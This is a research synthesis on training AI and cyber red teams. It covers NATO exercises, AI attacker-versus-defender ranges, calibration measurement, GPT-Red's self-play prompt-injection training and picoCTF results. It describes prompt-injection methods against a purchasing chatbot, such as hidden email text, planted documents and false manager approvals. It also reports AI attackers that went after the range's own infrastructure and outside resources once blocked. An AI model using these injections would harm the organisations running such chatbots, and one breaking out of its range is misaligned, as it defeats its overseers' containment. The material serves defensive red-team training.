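NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, which ended on 4 December, had about 1,800 participants over seven days, according to The Irish Times (2026). The Financial Times, as relayed by UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance's history in Estonia* (2026), put the number at just over 1,800. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) reports more than 2,000, while Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) gives 1,300, which matches the figure NATO Allied Command Transformation published for the previous year.

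Most people took part from their own countries, while about 200 exercise leaders worked in Tallinn. A NATO red team played an unnamed enemy. The teams defended digital versions of their own countries, rather than a fictional ally as in earlier years, while alarming headlines and misinformation appeared on their screens. Ireland had more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks, including soldiers, health service staff and 18 employees of the electricity company ESB, with lawyers on hand. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of the simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes.

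At this scale, people have to coordinate with others who have different jobs and incomplete information. An engineer may need to explain a technical problem to a lawyer while the power is failing. Sandra Murphy, a regimental sergeant major in Ireland's Defence Forces, told The Irish Times that "there is real pressure". A participant in the 2025 exercise compared it to juggling, solving a Rubik's cube and talking to a neighbour all at once, according to tportal's *NATO simulirao kako bi izgledao digitalni kolaps Europe*. Such pressure is hard to create in a tabletop exercise, but these accounts don't show whether the pressure improved anyone's performance.

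Cyber Coalition is mainly an exercise for defenders. Its 2025 director described it as a collaborative drill, not a contest, according to The Watch's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyber defense exercise* (2026). A red team could more easily copy a smaller event reported by the State of Maryland (2026). Over five days in May 2026, members of the Estonian Defence Forces attacked simulated power and rail networks from several places in Tallinn while American soldiers defended them.

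The organisers left AI out of Cyber Coalition 2026. Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, told The Irish Times, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise." The planners had concerns about security and ethics. Other NATO-linked exercises use AI. Crossed Swords, which trains people in offensive operations, introduced AI agents in November 2026, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. NATO operators built and deployed agents in an exercise that month with OpenAI's help, according to Tucker (2026) in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

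The omission limited what participants could practise. NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said AI could cut the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from years to hours or even minutes. A team that copes well with human attackers over a week may not be ready for attacks at that pace.

### Ranges whose defenders adapt

Most cyber ranges, like an old challenge lab, stay the same unless the player changes something. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders that watched for intrusions, blocked addresses and changed passwords during the attack. The attacker was also an AI agent. It used Claude Opus 4.6, as did the defenders in these results:

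| Simulated network | Attacker's result with no defender | Attacker's result against AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Company | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours | 0 machines in about 7 hours |

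Defending a single machine helped little because the attacker could go through a similar machine next to it. The cases where the attacker was blocked completely are weaker evidence of good defence than they appear. On the 30-machine network, the defenders cut off all the servers, which would also have stopped the company's own work. On the last network, the attacker had five sessions without a defender present, but only one session, of about seven hours, against a defender. A weaker AI defender also kept the attacker out of that network despite putting its firewall rules on the wrong computer, mainly because of strong passwords and other existing protections.

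On the company network, the defender changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in a record of the defender's commands. A fixed range couldn't have contained this weakness, because the defender created it during the exercise.

Opponents like this could help red-teamers keep their techniques current by making them change their plans. If the purchasing chatbot's defenders start checking every new supplier after the first false request, the attackers have to find a way to use an existing supplier. This training benefit is still a hypothesis, because the experiments included no human trainees. They also involved few runs, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the last two networks in the table.

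### Keeping the attack inside the exercise

AI agents reached outside systems during evaluations in 2026, so an exercise needs barriers that don't depend on the attackers' good behaviour. Agents have also gone outside the intended exercise on ranges, though on a smaller scale. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI attackers began targeting the software that ran the range, its management network and the defender's machine after defenders blocked them. On another range, an agent found published solutions online and used them to collect flags.

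The researchers responded by adding limits to the agents' instructions and putting attackers and defenders on separate machines. An agent can misread or ignore instructions, so the network should also enforce the limits. It is safest to isolate the range from the internet and the company's real systems. If the chatbot depends on a model that another company hosts, the organisers can allow that one connection through a gateway and block everything else.

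Every password and access key in the range should be a dummy that works nowhere else. The staff records should be invented, so that a successful theft exposes nobody. If each dummy credential is unique, an attempt to use one on a real system will alert the organisers that something has escaped the range.

Someone outside both teams should monitor the boundary and be able to cut the connection without the attackers' cooperation. Before the exercise begins, the organisers should test that the cutoff works and check the range for accidental openings. Before the exercise in Singapore, the AI system that generated attacks found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that nobody had meant to include.

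If the company used part of a live system, the red team has to remove every document it planted and the organisers have to revoke any temporary permissions. Otherwise, a planted price list left in the mailbox could trigger the attack weeks later, when an employee asks the chatbot to summarise old messages.

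## Do exercises make teams more capable or only more confident?

Exercises usually make people more confident and sometimes make them more capable. The clearest example of how confidence can rise with little gain in knowledge comes from *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*. Sena, Forde and colleagues (2021) tested doctors training in emergency medicine before and after a tabletop exercise. Their knowledge scores went from 63% to 64%, while their self-rated confidence in handling a similar disaster rose from 2 to 4 out of 5.

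Few studies let us compare gains in capability with gains in confidence. *Efficacy of simulation-based training for airway management in preparing hospitals*, a review of 20 studies on preparing hospitals for COVID-19, found only five with before-and-after figures for confidence and four for knowledge. There is even less evidence on AI red-teamers, so most of what follows comes from medicine and general cybersecurity.

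### A rise in confidence without a rise in knowledge

The residents worked in groups around a map of a sports arena where there had been an explosion. They set up treatment areas, sorted patients by urgency (triage), and shared out a limited number of ambulances and ventilators. The exercise took an hour, with a short lecture before it and a longer one after.

The study was small and had no control group. Eighteen residents took part and 13 answered the questions afterwards. The earlier survey went to all 29 residents in the programme and 22 replied, so some of the "before" answers may have come from people who never attended. The replies were anonymous, and the results compare two overlapping groups instead of following each person. The test had only eight questions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

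Sena and colleagues suggest that the residents learned different things because they took different roles. Perhaps only one or two people in each group practised triage. A red team would have the same problem if its best attacker chose every test while everyone else took notes.

The extra confidence may have been partly deserved. The exercise focused on organising a response, and the residents may have improved at that without learning more of the facts in the test, though the study can't show that they improved.

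### Why a group of nurses did learn more

Cha and Lee (2023), in *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, had a much better result with 29 nurses at a South Korean hospital. The nurses' average score on a knowledge test rose from 11.41 to 16.69 out of 19. Their ratings of their own competence also rose, from 67 to 79 out of 90. This study had no control group either.

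The nurses probably improved more because their programme taught more of what the test covered. Before the one-hour tabletop, they watched about 90 minutes of lectures on diseases such as Ebola and practised putting on protective clothing. About three quarters of their improvement came on questions about causes, transmission, symptoms and treatment, which the lectures had covered. The tabletop covered other matters, such as whom to tell about a case and how to move the patient. The residents had also heard a lecture, on triage, but it lasted 20 minutes at most. The nurses didn't have more room to improve, since both groups started with about 60% of the answers right.

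In *Comparison of the Effect of Lecturing and Tabletop Exercise Methods* (2020), Mirzaei, Eftekhari and colleagues randomly assigned 74 nurses in Iran to a lecture alone or a lecture and a tabletop exercise. Knowledge scores rose by 4.94 points with the lecture alone and 6.56 with both, so the tabletop seems to have added something, though less than the lecture did. The tabletop group reportedly had a higher total preparedness score before the training, which makes the comparison less reliable.

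For a red team, this suggests teaching a new technique directly and using the tabletop to practise deciding when to use that technique. A quiz on the technique would be an unfair way to judge such a tabletop.

### When "knowledge" means a self-rating

Some studies can't show a gap between confidence and knowledge because they measure only confidence. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* (Chan, Leis and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise for 52 staff from care homes and similar places in Toronto. Among the 30 who completed questionnaires before and after it, median self-rated readiness rose from 4 to 5 out of 5. The starting rating was already fairly high, although half of the 30 had never managed a respiratory outbreak other than COVID-19. Chan and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the higher ratings reflect knowledge.

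A study's summary doesn't always make clear that participants rated themselves. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tabletop competition improved the disaster knowledge of 90 nurses, but the nurses rated their own knowledge, on a scale from "absent" to "excellent". Judges also scored the teams on triage accuracy. Those scores would have been better evidence of improvement if the nurses had done a similar task beforehand.

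Self-ratings can rise much more than test scores. After an online course, the tested knowledge of 35 primary care staff rose from 6.6 to 7.4 out of 10, or 8% of the scale, according to *Primary care online training on multifactorial breast cancer risk*. Their ratings of their own knowledge rose by 34% of the scale, and about a quarter of them did worse on the second test than on the first. Mirlohi, Keyvanloo Shahrestanaki and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Smartphone-based Learning on the Knowledge, Attitude, and Perception*, compared nurses who learned about disasters on their phones with a control group. The phone group felt better prepared afterwards but did no better on knowledge.

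Even a rise in self-ratings may have little to do with the training. In *Effectiveness of an online training program for improving nurses' competencies*, researchers randomly assigned 81 nurses to a disaster course or a control group. A month later, the trained nurses rated themselves significantly higher than they had before the course, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the controls', so the course would have looked successful only if the study had no control group.

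### The evidence from cybersecurity

In *Measuring Learning in a Cyber Security Exercise*, Karjalainen, Puuska and Kokkonen (2020) surveyed students who had spent about two days defending a fictional company's computers. The 21 who finished the questionnaire gave two ratings from 1 to 10 for their knowledge of each of 44 topics, one for before the exercise and one for after it. The second rating was significantly higher on 36 topics.

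Nobody tested the students, and they rated both their earlier and their current knowledge after the exercise. People who expect to have improved may remember knowing less than they did. But an exercise can also show people how little they knew, which makes their later rating of that knowledge more realistic. Another 32 students started the questionnaire but did not finish it, so the results may also over-represent the keenest students.

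The ratings seem to reflect what students encountered. The eight topics without a significant rise were only a small part of the exercise. *Pedagogical Basis of Live Cybersecurity Exercises* (Karjalainen, 2021) describes an online version in which all 33 students answered and ratings rose on 43 topics. The exception was detailed analysis of network traffic, for which only one team had used a tool. This is reasonable evidence that the students didn't just raise every rating, but someone can encounter a topic without being able to do the work.

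Working professionals reported less change. Hurter, Maraj and colleagues (2025), in *Team Cybersecurity Training*, surveyed 82 of them after a cyber-range scenario of up to four hours. Of these, 26 felt more confident about managing real threats than before, 48 felt the same and eight felt less confident. Participants rated themselves only afterwards, with no measure of their performance. Many complained about unfamiliar tools. If someone discovers that they can't use an important tool, a fall in confidence may be the most useful result of the exercise.

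*EduSOC* (2026) is more informative because it included a knowledge test. Fifty students worked alongside AI incident responders in a simulated security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks. Their average confidence rose from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5. It rose most among management undergraduates (0.62) and least among postgraduate security students (0.26). But the postgraduates were the main group whose tested knowledge improved significantly. The groups were small, but a trainer who looked only at confidence would have misjudged who had learned most.

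The Regensburg trial of two cyber-range designs also tested knowledge, but only at the end of training. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) criticises this literature for evaluating training away from the job it is meant to change. A red team's job would include finding a weakness that nobody had planted and persuading an engineer to fix it.

### What happens months later

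None of these cybersecurity results comes from a test given months after the exercise. Medicine has more delayed tests, but their results conflict. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review, found five studies in which participants still knew more than before training when tested up to 12 months later. The training programmes in those studies lasted between 14 hours and four weeks, much longer than a typical tabletop exercise. The studies had no untrained control groups, and it is unclear how many people took the later tests.

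Other gains did not last. In *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, novice nurses' odds of passing a resuscitation test were six times as high right after training as before it, but six months later they were half what they had been before training. Forgetting alone can't easily explain a fall below the starting level, so the nurses may also have tried less hard on the last test. Cha and Lee report that Mirzaei's tabletop group also knew less four weeks after the exercise than immediately after it.

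Self-ratings can stay high for longer. *Effect of operational exercises on nurses' competence in dealing with disaster* (Aliakbari, Pirani and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 nurses at a hospital that ran a workshop, a tabletop and a practical drill with 35 at a hospital that didn't. The trained nurses' average rating of their own competence rose from 122 to 187 out of 244 and was still 187 three months later, while the control group's didn't rise. These ratings show that the nurses still felt competent, but they don't measure what the nurses could still do.

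One study in *Basic Life Support Training Methods for Health Science Students* found that after three months, knowledge was worse, confidence was about the same, and practical skill was better. A team that measured only one of the three could have concluded that the training had failed, made no difference or worked, depending on which it chose.

Confidence can also fall when people start the real job. *Preparing clinicians for practice* reviewed 23 papers on simulations of on-call hospital work, all of which reported greater confidence immediately afterwards. In one of them, the students were less confident six months later, when they were working as doctors, than they had been straight after the simulation. They may have lost some skill or found out how hard the work was.

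Researchers can measure behaviour some time after training. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* describes a randomised trial of 60 nurse educators in India that measured it after three months. The trained group did better than the control group, and nobody dropped out.

### When confidence helps and when it harms

A red-teamer needs enough confidence to act before she is certain. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the purchasing chatbot has just paid a false invoice, she should interrupt the payments manager, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and missing a false payment could cost thousands. A junior tester also needs confidence to tell a senior colleague that his plan misses an attack. Testers who assume that a hard test is beyond them may never attempt it, so they won't learn whether they could have done it.

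Overconfidence is most dangerous after a failed attack. Suppose 50 of 100 chatbots have a certain weakness. A tester who finds it 90% of the time will miss it in five of those 50. Her attacks will also fail on the 50 chatbots without it, so five of her 55 failures will be on weak chatbots, and a failed attack leaves about a 9% chance that the weakness is there. A tester who finds it only 30% of the time will miss it in 35 chatbots and fail on 85 in all, which leaves a 41% chance. If the second tester believes she is as good as the first, she will tell the company that its chatbot is probably safe when the odds are close to even.

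People are poor judges of whether their own confidence is justified. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with help from an AI system. The group that got no help calibrating its confidence had the least appropriate confidence, yet it rated its confidence as more appropriate than two of the groups that got help rated theirs. Some of the calibration methods also improved people's decisions.

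People can underestimate their performance as well as overestimate it. More than half of the people in *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) misjudged how well they had done at finding the location of a puzzle. Underconfidence appeared to be more common than overconfidence, though that may partly be a result of how the researchers measured it. People needed some competence before their confidence became a useful guide to their accuracy, so new red-teamers probably have the most to gain from feedback.

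### How to measure calibration

A team can measure calibration with ten tasks that its testers have never seen. Each task needs a time limit and a clear definition of success, such as getting a copy of the chatbot to request a purchase in at least three of ten attempts. Before starting, the testers read all ten tasks and privately write down their estimated chance of solving each one.

The organiser then scores each result as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure and squares the gap between the forecast and the result. The average over the ten tasks is the Brier score, and lower is better. A tester who forecasts 80% every time and solves five tasks has a squared gap of 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, so she scores 0.34. If she had forecast 50% every time, every squared gap, and therefore her score, would have been 0.25.

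| Forecasts by a tester who solves five of ten tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.34 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 70% for five tasks (solves four) and 30% for the other five (solves one) | 0.17 |

The tester in the last row does best because she has some idea of which tasks she can solve. This helps when a team has 16 hours and must choose what to attack.

Exaggeration and false modesty both make the score worse on average. If a tester's true chance of solving a task is *q* and she says *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². For a true chance of 50% and a forecast of 80%, that is 0.25 + 0.09, or 0.34. An honest, accurate forecast reduces the second term to zero, but the first term depends on how uncertain the task is.

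Easy tasks therefore produce low scores. Someone who says 90% every time and solves nine of ten tasks scores 0.09, though she is no better calibrated than someone who says 50% and solves five. The team should also look at the success rate and compare it with the average forecast. Ten tasks are also too few to judge one person with confidence. A tester with an 80% chance of solving each task would still solve six or fewer about one time in eight, so it is worth combining several rounds.

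The same method can test how testers interpret their failed attacks. After each failure, they could estimate the chance that someone else has already broken that target. The organiser would need to include some targets that other testers had broken and some that nobody had. A tester who keeps estimating 10% for targets that colleagues have broken shouldn't be declaring systems safe on her own.

Teams that can't prepare ten tasks can use a quicker check. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) compares the programming tasks that students said they had completed with those they could demonstrate in an oral exam, and measures the share of reported tasks that a student couldn't demonstrate. A red-team leader could ask testers to list the techniques they can use, then pick a few at random and ask for a demonstration.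 This will catch overconfidence but not underconfidence, because testers don't have to demonstrate techniques they left off their lists.

### Testing again on new tasks

To find out whether an exercise improved anyone's ability, a team should test people before it, straight after it and again about three months later. Each test needs new tasks, since a tester who remembers an earlier solution may appear to have kept the skill. The task sets will differ in difficulty, so the organiser should vary the order in which testers get them. Half of the team could do the exercise only after the last test, which would provide a control group without denying anybody the training.

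The later tests can also show whether people can use what they learned in a different setting. In *Digital Simulation Improves, Maintains, and Helps Transfer Health-Care Providers' Neonatal Resuscitation Knowledge*, participants trained on a computer simulator and faced a new scenario two months later. After five months, they treated a simulated newborn in a tabletop game with cards and a board. A red team that trained on the purchasing chatbot could take its last test on a customer-service agent with different tools.

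The testers should forecast their results each time. If someone forecasts 70% and solves seven of ten tasks straight after the exercise, then forecasts 70% again three months later and solves only four, she has become overconfident and probably needs practice before her next real test. Average skill losses over three months are small compared with the differences between people, so a team of six can't measure precisely how fast its skills decay. The results will be less biased if everyone takes the last test, including people who have been too busy to practise.

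## What should people practise when AI can carry out the attacks?

AI can now write and try out many attacks better than most people can, so red-teamers should spend more of their practice on choosing what to test and checking what an AI attacker reports. They probably still need some practice at attacking by hand, because it is hard to judge an attack without knowing how attacks work. There is little evidence on how much skill AI red-teamers lose when software does the attacking, and the closest studies concern students and general hacking competitions.

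### How GPT-Red outscored people

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against one another. In each round, the training program gives a defender a task, such as searching the web for a user. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and one place to put its text, such as a single search result. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack, much as a human tester would. The program checks that the final version stays within the rules, then lets the defender continue its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The program then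 adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used its own copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, whose scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red, replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and used GPT-5.1 as the target.

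GPT-Red and the human players didn't compete on equal terms. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the original contest, say that players differed widely in experience and could switch freely among 13 anonymised models. GPT-Red concentrated on one model. The tool it used to try out attacks can also report how likely the target was to write each word, while the players saw only the target's responses. So the 13% is a poor estimate of what a skilled person could do in a week of attacking GPT-5.1.

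In the same test, GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target first. It did much better when it could try attacks out. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, but this result suggests that other red teams could get some of the same benefit from a general model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. It has had less training in jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks spread over several messages. MIT Technology Review reported that it struggles with back-and-forth conversations, which human attackers handle easily. But OpenAI plans to train it more in all these areas, so a red team shouldn't plan its practice around these weaknesses for long.

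### What changed in picoCTF

In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a sudden change in picoCTF, a hacking competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students and the public. Its challenges mostly cover general cybersecurity, such as breaking codes and taking programs apart. More than 14,000 people took part in 2026.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
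| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | 81% | 100% |
| Points between first and fiftieth place | 1,500 | 0 |
| Median time until somebody solved a hard challenge | About 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Teams ranked 6 to 50 that finished everything within a day | 0% | 18% |

The times are those of the quickest team, so they are a poor measure of how a typical player performed. But ordinary players improved too. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years.

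AI is the most plausible explanation. Kearns and colleagues say that the challenges were no easier than before and that the results don't fit the pattern of a leak, in which weaker teams tend to solve a challenge in a late burst. But they have no direct data on AI use, because the platform can't detect which tools people run on their own computers.

Most worryingly, Kearns and colleagues found that the share of returning players who improved their percentile rank in a second competition fell from 84% before AI tools spread to 41% afterwards. They suggest that some of the later players relied on AI to raise their scores without becoming more skilled.

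The drop is weak evidence of that. A percentile compares a player with everyone else, so a player can improve a lot and still fall in the ranking if newcomers use capable AI. The later group was also larger, with 3,824 players compared with 800, and its players were probably less specialised on average. The earlier players all returned in 2022, when the organisers had expanded the beginners' track. If that attracted more novices, returning players could have risen in the ranking without getting better.

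Kearns and colleagues argue that an influx of talented players can't explain the 2026 results, because it would have raised everyone's performance, whereas returning players did worse. But strong newcomers would push returning players down the ranking, so an influx could produce the same pattern.

The picoCTF data give good reason to doubt that a high score shows what a person can do alone. The same doubt applies to recruiting AI red-teamers through contests such as ai_gon3_rogu3.

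### Failing to learn and forgetting

Studies that take the AI away are more informative. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, cite one by Zhou and colleagues in which hints from a language model helped beginner programmers fix errors, but the advantage disappeared when they had to work without the model. Kearns and colleagues cite a study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues to support the same point, that doing better with AI doesn't reliably make people better without it.

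These students failed to learn something, which is different from forgetting it. A red-teamer with ten years' experience who hands her attacks to an agent already has the skill but has stopped using it. The research on skill decay is a better guide to her case, though reading the agent's attacks every day may slow her loss. A new recruit who has only ever directed agents may never acquire the skill.

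### Making people show their work

Competition organisers can allow AI and still find out what people contributed. Since 2023, CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, has held a contest for people using language models. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain that teams must submit their full conversations with a model or, if they built an agent, its code and an unaltered record of what it did. Judges check that the recorded steps lead to the flag and give no points for a correct answer that the steps don't explain. In 2025, creativity made up 50% of the basic score, solved challenges 30% and the quality of the final presentation 20%. Teams could also earn a bonus for a well-documented autonomous agent, even if it solved nothing.

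One rejected entry shows why the records matter. Its program correctly broke an encryption scheme, step by step, and then printed a flag that somebody had typed into the code, so the judges couldn't tell whether the team had worked out the flag or copied it. In another entry, the user of a supposedly autonomous agent had sent it a message naming the vulnerabilities it was meant to find.

Teams that gave AI more control solved more of the 16 challenges in the 2025 standard contest. On average, the 17 teams that directed a model through conversation solved 2.7, the two with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and the three that combined both methods solved 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn that teams able to build agents probably had more experience to begin with. One exceptional team could also account for much of the difference, because the latter two groups were so small.

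The conversations show that requiring records doesn't make people think. In 29 of the 48 that Xi and colleagues analysed, the model led the work and the person mostly asked for answers, usually in about two exchanges. In seven, the person and the model reasoned together, over about ten exchanges. A language model sorted the conversations into these types, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked. An organiser could use such records to see who needs help, but Xi and colleagues haven't yet tested what participants learned.

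### People and AI in a live competition

Tang and colleagues studied how people use AI under time pressure. They held a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges on a university campus, gave 41 of the 95 players an AI assistant, and recorded their messages to it.

The players did not behave as they had expected. Before the contest, 80% expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, and most said they would want to understand its code before running it. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, players typically returned the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. People who intend to check an AI's work may therefore need to practise doing so under time pressure.

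Players with little knowledge of the subject tended to get stuck on hard challenges. They left important details out of their first request, then followed one wrong idea through many rounds. The better players told the assistant what they suspected and what they had seen, such as an odd delay in a server's reply.

Familiarity with AI made up for some missing knowledge. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges players said they had solved with AI. Of the players who had a lot of this expertise but knew little about the subject, 64% reached middling or high scores, though their experience with security challenges means they weren't complete novices. The highest scorers had expertise in both AI and the subject.

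Some beginners used the assistant as a teacher. One with no experience in any of the subjects kept asking it for explanations, used the answers in the next task, and finished second among the 12 players with no expertise. This player's main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best one cost less than $100 to run and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Its developers then helped it solve two of the five challenges it had failed, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. Comparing this second score with the human teams' scores isn't fair, because the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed.

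Their help still shows what a person can add. In one challenge, the agent was working on a computer without a screen but kept trying to open a program that needed one. A person experienced at taking programs apart told it to read the program's code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest. It used a model from 2025, and newer agents may need less help.

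### What people still decide

In all these contests, people had chosen the target and defined success. The same was true when GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine's AI agent. OpenAI's staff described the system, supplied a practice simulation and set three objectives, including cancelling another customer's order, and GPT-Red found ways to achieve them.

How people describe the job also affects what an automated attacker finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. The same AI attacker, using the same method throughout, produced 100 attacks from each set and tried each attack on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, about 20,800 gave usable results.

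| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly, in some detail, or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker. But the results for examples and definitions are less certain than they look. Some of the five original documents had examples or definitions and others didn't, but other differences between the documents could explain the gap.

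The effect of detail in the instructions was small overall and depended on the harm. For physical harm, attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly, and 5.3% when they named something as specific as making a particular poison. Specific instructions are still better for a team that needs to know about the poison, because a broad request lets the attacker collect easier and perhaps milder failures. An exercise also can't show that a system is safe from a harm that nobody asked the attacker to look for.

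The number of successes can mislead in another way. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Under the most effective of these, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

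He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling an agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse it in different words. Both tools had incentives to vary their attacks, but these measured differences in text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. The model then learned to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks but remained weak against others.

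The test was small, and the researchers chose its tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to luck, although the larger collection also did worse in three of the four comparisons. The researchers' system, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker when a successful attack uses a strategy it hasn't found before. Models retrained with PIPETTE failed on at most four of the same 40 tasks against attackers that kept rewriting their text. PIPETTE also changes how the model learns to defend itself, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone.

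Newer tools may take over more of this work. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another automated attacker and includes the variety of techniques among its results, noting that most earlier prompt-injection tools focused on success rates and efficiency. But somebody still has to decide which harms and which parts of a system a tool that searches for new techniques should explore.

### Exercises for working with AI

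The following exercises are inferred from this evidence and would need testing on red-teamers. They all use a test copy of the purchasing chatbot.

The first exercise is a round without AI help. A tester gets an unfamiliar version of the chatbot, an hour, and access to its logs. She has to cause one false payment and write down how it happened. On another day, she does a similar task with an agent to help her. If her results with the agent stay high while her solo results fall from one round to the next, she is probably losing skill. She doesn't need to write 500 variations by hand, since software does that well. These rounds are easiest to run in one room. Kearns and colleagues likewise expect fair comparisons between people to depend more on local events, where participants can see one another's work, than on an anonymous global scoreboard.

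Explaining a solution aloud makes it harder for testers to rely on an answer they don't understand. Suppose an AI agent has found an email that gets a chatbot to pay a false invoice. The tester tells a colleague that it worked because the email quoted a genuine order number. The colleague asks what would happen without the number. The tester predicts that the chatbot would refuse, and they try it several times. If the chatbot usually pays anyway, the explanation was wrong, even though the attack worked. The prediction is more useful than the explanation, because an AI could have written a fluent explanation for the tester.

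People also need practice at catching an agent's false findings. In picoCTF 2026, some players' agents found websites that claimed to list the answers, copied made-up flags from them, and submitted the flags without anyone checking. Some of the players later asked the organisers to get the websites taken down. For a red team, an organiser could prepare ten reports from an agent, of which six are correct and four are wrong in different ways:

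- The chatbot said it had paid an invoice, but the payment log shows nothing.
- The payment is real, but the chatbot pays the same invoice without the hidden text.
- The agent's program prints "attack succeeded" whatever the chatbot does.
- The agent changed a setting that a real attacker couldn't reach.

The tester has 90 minutes to decide which reports to send to the engineers. The organiser should count the genuine findings she rejects as well as the false ones she accepts, or the tester may learn to distrust every report. The time limit is important because players in the live competition meant to check the AI's work but mostly didn't.

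In the last exercise, testers direct an agent towards risks that nobody has tested. Each tester gets the same agent and 500 attempts. Suppose one tester's first 250 attempts produce 100 false payments. She sorts them by technique and finds that in 94 of them, the agent claimed a manager had already approved the invoice. She should count those 94 as one technique, then look for what the agent hasn't tried. Perhaps it has never given new bank details for an existing supplier, or sent an invoice as an image. She writes new instructions for the remaining attempts, some broad and some specific, since it's hard to know beforehand which will work better.

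The organiser should score new kinds of failure and how much harm each could do, and ignore the success rate. Planting one vulnerability that the agent is unlikely to find with its original instructions gives the organiser a known answer to check against. One tester's share of the attempts should also go to an agent that writes its own instructions. If that agent finds as much as the people do, the people aren't adding much at this stage.

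New testers could use an assistant that makes them do some of the thinking. Tang and colleagues propose one that asks for a learner's hypothesis before giving a hint, explains ideas before giving commands, and offers less help as the learner improves.

### Should red-teamers still practise by hand?

The case for stopping is that practice time is limited and AI is already better at much of the work. An agent that costs less than $100 nearly won a university contest. The wordings people memorise also go out of date quickly, as the fake chain of thought did on OpenAI's models. Red-teamers could spend those hours on threat models, where many of them seem weak. They will also normally have AI during a real test, so a round without it may measure a skill they no longer need.

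One reason to keep practising is that agents sometimes fail. The person who rescued the agent in the live competition knew how to take a program apart, while players with less knowledge followed the AI into dead ends. Someone who has never traced a false payment through a log may not notice when an agent traces one wrongly. People also find attacks that software misses. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI takes attacks people have invented and asks GPT-Red to find all the variations. And AI help isn't always available. Some models refuse to assist with attacks, as players in the live competition found, and a client may not allow an outside company's model to read its staff records.

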